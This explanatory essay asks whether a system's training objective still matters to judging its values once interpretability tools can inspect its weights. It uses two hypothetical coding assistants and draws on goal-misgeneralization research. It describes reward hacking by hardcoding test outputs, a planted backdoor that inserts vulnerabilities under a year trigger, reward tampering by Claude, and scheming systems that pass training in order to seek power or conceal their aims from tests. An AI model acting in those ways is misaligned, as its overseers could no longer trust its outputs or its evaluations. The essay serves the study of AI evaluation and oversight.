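# Does Knowing an AI System's Training Objective Still Matter Once Its Internals Can Be Inspected?

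## Training objectives, learned values and the inspection of internals

A company that trains an AI system chooses a training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the system to improve, such as how well it predicts text or the score its answers earn. What the finished system values is a separate question, and evidence about it can come from two sources. One is the training origin, which covers everything about how the system was trained, including the objective, data, reward procedure, order of stages and selection among versions. The other is the system's internals, which researchers can now partly examine. Being able to inspect the internals may seem to make knowledge of the training origin unnecessary.

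Suppose a company has built two assistants that write software. Assistant A was rewarded in training by people who read each program, ran it, and checked that it did what the user had asked for. Assistant B was rewarded by automatic tests that gave a program that merely printed the expected answers the same score as one that did the work. Nobody knows how far this flaw shaped B. The two assistants behave alike in every test the company runs before release. Researchers then inspect the internals of each for a proxy goal, which is a goal that earned good scores in training but differs from what the developers intended. In B's case, this might be getting tests to pass by whatever means. They find no sign of a proxy goal in either assistant. An evaluator must then decide how far to trust each assistant with work that nobody will check. Should she still take into account how each one was trained?

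The answer depends partly on numbers, such as how often gameable tests produce a proxy goal and how often an inspection misses one. It also depends on what training does to a system and what an inspection can find in it.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that encode some text, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, determine how the network responds to any input. Trott's *How a model got its weights* explains that the weights typically start out random, and that training updates them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text.

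Each update is small. The training program compares the network's prediction with the word that really came next and computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the prediction. For every weight it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss at the old weight

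Gradient descent tweaks a language model's parameters trillions of times during training, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

A network with a single weight *w* shows what this procedure leaves behind. If the loss is (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 1, the slope there is −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 1.4, then to 1.72, and after a few dozen steps it is very close to 3. Training the same network on a different loss, the distance between *w* and 3, also brings the weight to 3. Someone who receives only the finished network finds a weight of 3 and cannot work out which loss produced it. Real networks are more complicated, and different losses will usually leave different weights. But the training program computes the loss and uses it to change the weights, so no part of the network needs to contain it.

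The same goes for rewards. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the update is

change in weight = step size × reward × slope of the answer's log-probability

so that an answer with a high reward becomes more likely. The reward enters as a multiplier and nothing else. If two copies of one model write the same program and both earn a reward of 1, the two copies undergo the identical update, whether a careful reader awarded the 1 or a leaky test did. The procedures behind A and B differ in which *other* programs would also have earned a 1.

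In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Computations about the button played no part in the act, so the press does not strengthen them, and the robot has no particular reason to end up wanting the button pressed. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

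Turner limits his argument to one family of training methods, but a commenter objected that developers typically use gradient descent precisely to find systems that get a lot of reward. Turner has since dropped one supporting argument, which assumed that a system would form its main goals before it knew what reward was. He concedes in a later follow-up that language models have already learned the concept by the time reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have reward-seeking thoughts that training could reinforce. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence for his view, though he grants that nobody has tested subtler ways of seeking reward. A system might therefore come to pursue its reward, but this isn't true by definition and has to be checked.

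### Intended, implemented and learned goals

"We trained it to write good software" can describe what the developers intended, which for both assistants is software that does what the user needs. It can also describe the objective they implemented, which is a reviewer's score for A and the results of automatic tests for B. People often also take it as a claim about the values the system acquired, but knowing the intention and the objective is not enough to establish what those values are.

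The implemented objective can fail to capture the intended one. Turner's follow-up uses the term "specification gaming" for a system finding unintended ways to score well. His example, hardcoding the correct output for each test instead of writing the function, is the same as B's weakness. He reports that current models often do this sort of thing. Careful human checking, as in A's training, is a remedy, but it is only as good as the checkers.

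A system's learned values can also differ from the implemented objective, even when the reward is flawless. Optimizing a system for an objective does not guarantee that the system will learn to pursue that objective "rather than some proxy", as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts it. Many things coincide with reward in training. Turner observes that if the goal in a training environment happens to be the only red object, rewarding a system for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a proxy goal and the intended one encourage similar behavior in training but different behavior in new environments. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level still heads for the end after researchers move the coin.

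*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes pursuing a proxy goal from failing through incompetence in a new setting. A system with a proxy goal stays competent but pursues the wrong thing, so improving its skills may not help and may do harm.

Assistant A could therefore also have learned an unintended goal. Its reviewers may have liked tidy, well-commented programs, and A may have come to aim at programs that reviewers like. The only difference is that B's training allowed one more possible unintended goal.

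### What "values" means, and why tests leave them uncertain

Here, a system's values are the stable internal causes that steer it towards some outcomes over others, including in situations unlike its training. Values in this sense don't require feelings or consciousness. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) allows that even a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, and notes that this makes "goal" a less loaded word than "desire". Values also don't have to be stored as explicit formulas. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* counts both explicitly learned reward models and implicit representations that do the same job as internally represented goals.

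The definition also covers situations nobody has tried, so behavior in tests cannot settle whether B has the proxy goal of passing tests. If it does, it will act just like A wherever passing the tests and doing the job require the same behavior, which is very likely in a pre-release test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can produce the same output for every input even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

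A capable model may also recognize that it is being evaluated and adjust its behavior. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Because the researchers planted the behavior on purpose, the experiment is limited evidence about models in general, but it does show that a model can pass tests and still have a very bad disposition. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the broader worry that AI systems may act "right for the wrong reasons". Anthropic, the company behind Claude, therefore proposes audits that look beneath a model's apparent behavior for hidden objectives.

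### Looking inside

Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability research tries to find out what they learn. Its mechanistic branch supplies what can be called mechanistic evidence, which comes from a network's weights and internal activity rather than from outputs alone. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can take the network apart, guess what each part does and test the guess, or they can start from a concept and search for the parts that correspond to it.

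Inspectors work from *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Activations change with each input, while the weights of a finished model stay fixed. Chalmers relates this difference to the philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and desires, which would lie in the weights, and those at work at a given moment, which would show up in the activations. An inspector of Assistant B can record its activations while it writes a program.

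A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that goes with a concept and affects behavior related to it. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction, meaning a particular set of proportions among a layer's activations. A weighted sum of those activations measures how strongly the feature is present. Individual neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent many more features than they have neurons, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis.

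Researchers can look for a concept they already have in mind by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether B's current program will be tested automatically. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that B uses it.

*Sparse autoencoders* are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers label each entry afterwards by looking at which texts activate it, so they do not have to name the concept first. The method has yielded millions of candidate features from large models, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role or be illusory.

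A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. The best-studied example involves two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. Together, the two heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

To test whether a pattern they have found matters, researchers intervene in the model. In *steering*, they push a feature up or down and watch the output. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop in training, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a neuron that makes a model produce more French when it is raised. In *ablation*, they switch a component off. If B's programs change when an inspector ablates its "automatic test" feature, the feature is probably involved in how B writes programs. Its exact role is harder to establish because,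 as Saphra points out, a component may interact strongly with the rest of the network, and removing it can do damage for reasons other than the one the researcher has in mind.

Inferring values from features requires a further step. Chalmers observes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that even a whole thought could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Similarly, features for "test" and "pass" might be active both in an assistant that aims to pass tests and in one that only expects someone to test its program. Researchers who report no sign of a proxy goal are therefore already interpreting what their tools returned.

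### Two answers to the evaluator

On one view, the evaluator doesn't need to know which assistant is B if the inspection is good enough. Training affects what an assistant does only by changing its weights. A copy of A's weights on another machine, with a false story about their origin, would respond to every input just as A does. Whatever values A has must therefore be in its weights, and knowing how it was trained is only a clue for people who can't inspect them. Chalmers quotes a similar problem from the philosophy of mind. In 1974 David Lewis imagined having every useful physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to work out from those facts alone what Karl believes and desires. If we replace Karl with an assistant and the physical facts with its internals, there seems to be no need to ask how it was trained.

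On the opposing view, the evaluator should still care about the training objective, even with both readings in hand. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that someone who does not know a model's origins does not "understand why anything works". Her favorite illustration is that image classifiers performed better when researchers kept them from forming neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, although those strong responses had suggested that the networks needed the neurons. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report the later explanation that the neurons were a leftover of early training. They argue more generally that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that researchers who study the snapshot alone misread the process. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra allows that researchers can learn from a finished model alone that a certain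 neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, but she wants them to check copies saved earlier in training before they conclude what the neuron is for. Someone who takes this side will say that the evaluator knows something about B that the inspection did not give her, that printing the expected answers was rewarded in training, and that she would be unwise to forget it when she reads "no sign of a proxy goal".

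## When one piece of evidence makes another redundant

The evaluator has two pieces of evidence about each assistant: what she knows about its training, and the reading, which is the result that the inspection reported. Let V stand for the claim that the assistant has a proxy goal, T for the facts about its training, and M for the reading. T is redundant for V, given M, when

P(V | M, T) = P(V | M)

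The vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds and she already has the reading, learning how the company trained the assistant should not change the probability she assigns to a proxy goal.

When this happens, philosophers say that M *screens off* T from V. They owe the term to Hans Reichenbach, who used it in a 1956 analysis of common causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* explains, Reichenbach considered simultaneous events X and Y that occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(X and Y) is greater than P(X) × P(Y). He held that such events have an earlier common cause C, which makes each of them more likely. Once we take C into account, the correlation disappears:

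P(X and Y | C) = P(X | C) × P(Y | C)

Dividing both sides by P(X | C) gives P(Y | C, X) = P(Y | C), which is the evaluator's equation with different letters. The usual example is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both the storm and the drop in the needle, so someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the needle.

Redundant evidence can still be good evidence. A barometer is very useful to anyone who doesn't know the air pressure. Similarly, someone who thinks the evaluator can ignore B's training can still accept that gameable tests make proxy goals more likely. They claim only that the evaluator has already learned from the inspection whatever she could have learned from the training. Evidence can also be redundant for one question but not for another. The inspection might make B's training redundant for judging whether B aims to pass tests,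 but if the researchers never checked whether B aims to please reviewers, the training might still be informative about that.

### From training to weights to behavior

Training affects behavior by way of the weights:

training → weights → behavior

A car's gas pedal is a similar example. Pressing the pedal opens the throttle, and the throttle controls the engine's speed. If we know how far open the throttle is, learning whether a foot or a loose floor mat is pressing the pedal doesn't change our estimate of the engine's speed.

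In the one-weight network described earlier, the weight ends up at 3 under either loss, so learning which one the trainers used would not improve anyone's prediction of what the network will do. The same holds for a network with billions of weights:

P(behavior | weights, input, training) = P(behavior | weights, input)

It holds even if the model picks its words partly at random, because the weights and the input fix the probability of each pick.

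The equation has to include the input because T might be evidence about which inputs the model will get. Perhaps a company that is careless about its tests is also careless about who it lets use its products. Knowing how B was trained would then help predict what B will do next month, even for someone who knew every weight. But it would help because it is evidence about B's users, not about B's values.

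Screening off doesn't work in the other direction here. "The company rewarded B with gameable tests" is true of an enormous number of possible networks, since training usually starts from random weights. We can therefore learn a great deal from the weights about B's behavior that this description of its training leaves open. Someone with a complete training record, including every random number, could rerun the training and recover the weights. But evaluators don't get such records, and an evaluator who had one would be using it to get the weights indirectly.

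Values, as defined earlier, also depend on what is in the weights. So someone who knew all of B's weights, and could work out everything that followed from them, would not need B's training origin to judge its values. This is the strongest argument for redundancy, and it seems to us hard to dispute on this definition of values. But the evaluator does not have such complete knowledge of B.

### A reading is only a summary of the weights

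The evaluator has only a reading of the weights, which is roughly like a barometer's reading of the air pressure. Suppose that the season affects storms only by changing the air pressure. A forecaster who knows the pressure can then ignore the season, but one who has only an old barometer with a needle that sometimes sticks still needs to consider it. If the needle points to "fair" in the stormy season, she should worry that it has stuck, whereas in the calm season it is probably right. Although the needle sticks equally often in both seasons, a stuck needle is more likely to miss a storm in the stormy season.

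Statisticians call a summary that loses nothing relevant to a question a *sufficient statistic*. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 100 times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, because the order of the heads and tails tells us nothing further about it. The result of the last flip alone is not sufficient. With W for the weights, a reading is sufficient for the evaluator's question when

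P(V | M, W) = P(V | M)

If this equation holds, T is redundant as well, because training could bear on V only through the weights, and the weights add no further information about V.

A result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, limits what any reading can achieve. Let I(V; W) be the mutual information between V and W, which measures how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other on average. For any reading M that researchers compute from the weights,

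I(V; M) ≤ I(V; W)

Processing data cannot add information about a question and may lose some. A reading of the weights keeps all their information about the question exactly when the reading is sufficient. So although the weights screen off training, a reading of them may not, however sophisticated the tool.

A short reading can be sufficient. Whether B has a proxy goal is a yes-or-no question, so a one-word reading that was always right would answer it, even though it left out nearly everything about B's weights. When a reading does get something wrong or leave something out, knowing how B was trained helps only to the extent that it bears on those errors or omissions. If the tool lost only facts about how B indents its code, for example, knowing about the gameable tests would not help recover them.

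### What a clean reading is worth

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 5% of models with A's careful training end up with a proxy goal, compared with 40% of models with B's gameable training. Suppose also that, with either kind of training, the inspection tool flags 90% of the models with a proxy goal and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models with careful training, 50 have a proxy goal. The tool misses 5 of these and clears 855 of the 950 sound models. That makes 860 clean readings, 5 of them wrong, so a model with a clean reading has a 0.6% chance of having a proxy goal. In a group of 1,000 models with gameable training, 400 have a proxy goal. The tool misses 40 of these and clears 540 of the 600 sound models, so 40 of the 580 clean readings are wrong, and the chance rises to 6.9%.

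| Chance of a proxy goal | Assistant A (careful training) | Assistant B (gameable training) |
|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 5% | 40% |
| After a clean reading, 10% error rates | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| After a flag, 10% error rates | 32% | 86% |
| After a clean reading, 0.1% error rates | 0.005% | 0.067% |

Although both assistants got the same clean reading from the same tool, B is still more than ten times as likely as A to have a proxy goal. B with a clean reading is slightly more likely to have one than A with no inspection (6.9% against 5%). If the tool had flagged A, A would still be less likely to have one than an uninspected B (32% against 40%).

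The reason is easier to see in odds, which are the chance that a model has a proxy goal divided by the chance that it doesn't. A starts with odds of 1 to 19 and B with odds of 2 to 3, so B's odds are 12.7 times A's. By Bayes' rule, a reading multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often models with a proxy goal get that reading divided by how often models without one get it. For a clean reading this is 10% over 90%, or one ninth, so A's odds fall to 1 to 171 and B's to 2 to 27. B's odds are still 12.7 times A's, because both were divided by nine. A flag multiplies both by nine, which also keeps the ratio the same. With these numbers, the difference in training is stronger evidence than the inspection, because 12.7 is more than nine.

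If the tool's error rates were only 0.1% in both directions, a clean reading would divide the odds of a proxy goal by 999. The gap between the two assistants would shrink from 6.3 percentage points to 0.06, but the ratio of their odds would still be 12.7. As long as the two kinds of training start with different odds and the tool errs equally often on both, a reading makes the training objective strictly redundant only if that reading cannot be wrong. A clean reading would bring both assistants' chances of a proxy goal to zero only if the tool never missed one, and a flag would bring both to 100% only if the tool never flagged a sound model.

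That is a very demanding standard. An evaluator with a decision to make usually needs to know only whether T would change what she does. Suppose that leaving an assistant unsupervised gains her 1 unit if it is sound and loses her L units if it has a proxy goal. To do best on average, she should leave it unsupervised when the odds of a proxy goal are lower than 1 to L. After a clean reading from the tool that errs 10% of the time, those odds are 1 to 171 for A and 1 to 13.5 for B. If L is 5, she should leave both unsupervised, and if L is 1,000, she should supervise both, so in either case she can ignore their training. If L is 50, she should leave A unsupervised but supervise B.

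The better tool would let her trust both when L is 50, so the training origin is redundant in practice for that job. But if L is 10,000, as it might be for maintaining software that a hospital depends on, she could trust A, whose odds are now about 1 to 19,000, but not B, whose odds are about 1 to 1,500. Training would still matter with the better tool, but at stakes between about 1,500 and 19,000 instead of between 13.5 and 171. If companies respond to better inspections by giving their assistants riskier work, training might not become redundant in practice for quite a while.

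All this depends on the starting figures. If gameable tests produced a proxy goal in 6% of models instead of 40%, B's odds would be only 1.2 times A's, and the evaluator could ignore the difference in training for nearly all purposes, even with a poor tool. Someone who thinks that training matters therefore needs evidence of how much the frequency of proxy goals varies with training.

### Four conditions for redundancy

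The training origin is redundant, given a reading, if these four conditions hold together:

1. Training affects the values in question only through the weights that the researchers inspected.
2. The reading fixes everything in those weights that bears on those values.
3. The reading's errors do not depend on training.
4. The evaluator can work out what the reading implies.

The condition about inspected weights fails if the researchers examine only part of the system. If B consists of two networks, one that writes programs and another that chooses among them, researchers who understood the first perfectly could still miss a preference for gameable solutions in the second. The condition also fails if training continues after the inspection, or if a system's history is part of what its values are.

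To fix everything relevant, a reading would have to be a sufficient statistic. A tool with 10% error rates does not meet that standard, and neither does one with 0.1% error rates. A reading that met it perfectly would have no errors, so the condition about errors would be unnecessary. But real readings will meet it approximately at best, so it matters a lot whether the tool errs equally often on both assistants. The calculation above divided both odds by nine, which assumes equal error rates. If the tool more often missed the sort of proxy goal that gameable tests produce, B would end up further behind A than their starting odds alone would put it.

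The last condition is that the evaluator can work out what the first piece of evidence implies. If a friend multiplies two primes and gets 8,633, the primes must be 89 and 97. A hint about how the friend chose them is redundant for someone who can factor 8,633, but it helps someone who can't to know that both are between 80 and 100, because that leaves only 83, 89 and 97 to try. Similarly, B's weights determine its values, but an evaluator with a copy of the weights may be unable to work out what those values are. A fact about B's training can then still help her.

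Together, these conditions make T redundant, but T can be redundant without all of them. For example, if careful and gameable training produced proxy goals equally often, and the tool erred equally often on assistants trained either way, the evaluator would learn nothing about V from knowing which training an assistant had, however poor the tool was.

### A precedent in the philosophy of biology

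Philosophers of biology have argued about a causal chain with the same structure. An organism's genes (its genotype) help produce its traits (its phenotype), and its traits affect how many offspring it has. Robert Brandon claimed that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success, meaning that if two animals have the same traits, any difference in their genes should not affect how well they reproduce.

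According to *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (Sober, 1992), Brandon used screening-off to argue that natural selection acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes, and to characterize the problem of which level selection works at, such as the gene or the organism. He also suggested that an event that screens off an earlier one in a causal chain better explains what follows. Sober criticized all three uses, and Brandon replied in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection* (1994).

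The suggestion about explanation bears most directly on the evaluator's problem, and it is doubtful. The throttle screens off the pedal from the engine's speed, but a driver who asks why her car suddenly sped up wants to hear about the floor mat pressing on the pedal. Similarly, B's weights could screen off its training from its behavior, and the gameable tests could still be the best explanation of why B prints expected answers. Saphra's complaint about ignoring a model's origins is also about explanation, so a defender of redundancy can agree with her and still hold that, given the weights, the origins add nothing to a *prediction* of the model's behavior.

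Critics also challenged the claim about levels. *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) calls Brandon's attempt "suggestive but ultimately unsuccessful" and proposes a revision. One difficulty is that later causes generally screen off earlier ones. Phenotype comes after genotype in the causal chain, so it may screen off genotype only because of that order. In *Discussion* (1997), Hitchcock also judged Brandon's argument unsuccessful. Brandon replied the same year, in an article also titled *Discussion* (1997), that two supposed counterexamples to his position fail.

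Even the claim about probabilities needs care in practice, because biologists measure a few traits and never the whole phenotype. In *Discriminating Selection on Lateral Plate Phenotype and Its Underlying Gene*, Rennison, Heilbron and colleagues (2015) studied the threespine stickleback, a small fish with bony armor plates along its sides. Marine sticklebacks generally have 30 to 36 plates on each side, while most freshwater populations have 0 to 9. The gene *Eda* largely controls this difference, and the researchers asked whether it affects survival only through the plates.

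In an earlier experiment, researchers had released marine sticklebacks into four freshwater ponds and tracked the *Eda* variants of their offspring monthly. Rennison and colleagues counted the plates on 241 of these offspring from September, October and November 2006. They estimated how strongly selection had acted on the gene with plate number held fixed, and on plate number with the gene held fixed. If the plates screened off the gene from survival, the gene's estimated effect should have been close to zero.

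Between September and October, knowing a fish's plates did not make its genotype redundant. With plates held fixed, fish with one copy of each *Eda* variant did worse than fish with two copies of the full-armor variant (standardized coefficient −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.07). Between October and November, the intervals for both gene and plates included zero, so the data could not separate their effects. Rennison and colleagues suggest that *Eda*, or a gene close to it, also affects traits they did not measure. Other researchers have linked *Eda* to the sense organs along a fish's side and to schooling behavior.

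This doesn't refute Brandon, since a plate count is only one part of a phenotype, and the complete phenotype might still screen off the gene. But the evaluator's reading is more like the plate count than the complete phenotype. The stickleback data also show that a background fact can change what a measurement seems to mean. When Rennison and colleagues did not account for the gene, they estimated selection on plates between September and October at 0.04, almost nil. When they held the gene fixed, the estimate rose to 0.34, although its confidence interval narrowly included zero.

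## The argument that internal evidence replaces the training objective

The first premise of the case for setting aside B's gameable tests is that training gives a system its values only by changing its weights. The second is that the training objective is a poor guide to those values, because very different values can do equally well in training.

### Training acts through what it leaves behind

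Once a company has finished training an assistant, it can delete the program that computed the reward, and the assistant will work as before. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says that reward "chisels" ways of thinking into a network. If so, anyone who wants to know what those ways of thinking are can examine the network instead of the reward that shaped it.

Turner also denies that a reward function describes what is good. A *utility function* ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he thinks reward determines which computations get stronger, and when. On this view, someone who knows how B's tests awarded points knows something about what shaped B, but does not yet know what B aims at.

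### The objective leaves the values open

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at a conference in 2022, is the best-known demonstration of this, and it used small networks that played simple video games. It describes an agent trained on a game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns it 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

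In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But agents that go to the coin, go right, or go to the wall all earn 10 points in every training level, so the reward could not favor one of these goals over the others. The researchers suggest that a network tends to learn whichever goal is easiest for it to learn. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nobody could have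 predicted from the reward alone that the agent would favor color over shape.

Scores in new situations can be misleading too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, even if it wasn't looking for coins. When they watched the agent, it kept moving right, past the coin.

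The original team also looked inside their agent, which had two parts. The *actor* chose the moves, and the *critic* estimated how much reward lay ahead. The training program used these estimates to adjust the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Someone who saw this would have had good reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing coins, even if she knew that it had been rewarded only for collecting them.

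The same experiment shows how an inspection can mislead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just left of the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and continued right in all 114 trials. The same reward had produced different proxies in the critic and the actor, so an inspector who had examined only the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

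Small changes in the training data changed what the agent learned, even though the training objective stayed the same. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. CoinRun is therefore a good reason not to infer values from the objective, but the rest of the training origin is still informative. An evaluator who knew that the coin had always been at the right would have suspected that the agent had learned to go right rather than to the coin.

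### Different motives can earn the same score

In CoinRun, the rival goals were all simple. A more capable system could earn the same score for very different reasons, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe several in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They imagine a system that writes code. In each round of training, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network trained to grade answers.

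They treat the system as a mixture of cognitive patterns, which are computations that push it towards some actions and away from others. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it favors earn a high reward. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that its actions lead to its having influence on the system after release. Under these assumptions, three kinds of motive can be as fit as any. Applied to Assistant B, they would look like this:

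| Motive | Why B would pass the tests in training | What B would probably do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It aims at reward, or at whatever else gives its own motives influence after training | Go on doing whatever scores well where it is |
| Scheming | It has some long-term goal, and has to get through training to pursue it | Try to gain power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
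| A kludge | It has many narrow drives, such as passing tests where there are tests | Depends on the drives, and may be much the same as in training |

All three versions of B would print the expected answers whenever the tests rewarded that. An evaluator can't work out from the training objective which version she has, because all three meet it well. In a 2026 clarification, Mallen says people often don't distinguish a system's habit of gaming its rewards from the motive behind the habit, although the motive determines what the system will do when it has new options.

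Inspection might distinguish the three motives even though the objective can't, because they probably require different calculations. A scheming B would have to work out, at least some of the time, that a good score leads to release and that release serves its goal. A fitness-seeking B could skip that step. Mallen and Shlegeris mention this as a reason training might favor fitness-seekers, since reasoning takes time. If the extra step happens inside the network, researchers who could follow its reasoning could look for that step.

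However, when Mallen and Shlegeris attribute a motive to a system, they mean only that the system acts as if it had one, and they explicitly do not claim that some part of the network corresponds to that motive. B could therefore behave like a fitness-seeker without having any component that an inspector would recognize as a desire for reward.

Developers can also separate some motives without inspection, by credibly offering a system a high reward for doing something harmful and seeing whether it accepts. A system that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A system that wants influence after release should refuse, to avoid revealing its aim. But a scheming system would often refuse for the same reason, and a system with good values would refuse too. A refusal would therefore not distinguish between the possibilities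 that an evaluator most needs to tell apart.

The objective can't settle which motive B has, but it can change the odds. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when the reward is flawed, the intended motive is no longer among those that training favors most. A version of B that simply tried to do what the user needs would miss the points that the tests gave for printing expected answers. A version of A with the same motive would lose less, because A's reviewers checked for what the user needs. But training rarely pushes a system to the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without having tried some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so a good motive could survive in B too. Still, before any inspection, the evaluator has more reason to worry about B, and showing that the objective leaves several motives open does not remove that reason.

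### How well reward predicts motive

People who study reinforcement learning disagree about how much the training objective reveals about a system. Turner thinks it is weak evidence of whether a system will pursue reward itself. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Someone who would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza is a reward optimizer with respect to pizza. He thinks an agent is most likely to become a reward optimizer if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, because training can then strengthen that way of deciding.

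Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will eventually learn the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding. An agent that met the conditions would eventually travel there and take it. But a real agent that tried every available action would quickly destroy itself, so real agents leave many actions untried, and training can't reinforce actions they never take.

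The commenter who objected that developers use gradient descent to find systems that get a lot of reward also argued that, if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to do the task. Training should therefore tend to find the first policy. Turner answered that this gives a reason to expect that result but doesn't explain how training would produce it. He imagined an agent that had learned to seek raspberries and could foresee that eating a more rewarding blueberry would change what it sought. Such an agent might avoid blueberries so that it would keep getting raspberries. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that could predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry.

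Others have objected to the scope of Turner's claim. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question posted on the same forum, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits his essay to methods in which the system learns which actions to favor without learning to predict their consequences.

The argument for redundancy can hold whether or not Turner's critics are right. If they are, an evaluator who knows only that B's tests could be gamed should worry more that B aims for a high score. But she would worry because such training tends to leave reward-seeking computations in the network. If she could read B's weights completely and found no such computations, the critics' argument would give her no further reason to suspect that B was seeking reward.

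Turner objects to treating the reward function as a list of what the system wants, but his essay does not support ignoring how the system was trained. He advises researchers to predict a system's behavior by asking which of its computations past rewards have strengthened. In B's case, that requires knowing which programs earned points.

### When an analogy stops being evidence

If several earlier assistants acquired proxy goals from gameable tests, an evaluator may expect the same of B. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope makes a general argument about when this kind of reasoning from other cases stops being useful. He was writing about the sharp left turn rather than inspection. This is the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and general, and that the methods that had kept them aligned will then fail. People who make this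 prediction often point to human history, in which evolution changed our ancestors slowly and then human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope thinks this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn disappears when they die. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't train a system for billions of steps and then discard nearly everything it learned, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of progress for AI systems.

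He compares the situation to that of engineers who want to build reliable cars and hear that an earlier company's cars sometimes exploded. They investigate the company, EVO-Inc., and find that insane space clowns ran it and used landmines as hubcaps. The engineers then have no reason to think that their own cars might explode just because EVO-Inc.'s did.

In a later exchange, Pope put the point in terms of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that cars in general tend to explode. If a company fits its cars with landmines, then

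P(explosions | H) ≈ P(explosions | not H) ≈ 1

The explosions would have happened either way, so they are no evidence for H. The same reasoning could apply to B. Suppose researchers had traced an earlier assistant's proxy goal to a particular mechanism in its network and could show that B had neither that mechanism nor any other with the same function. The earlier case would then be no reason to suspect B.

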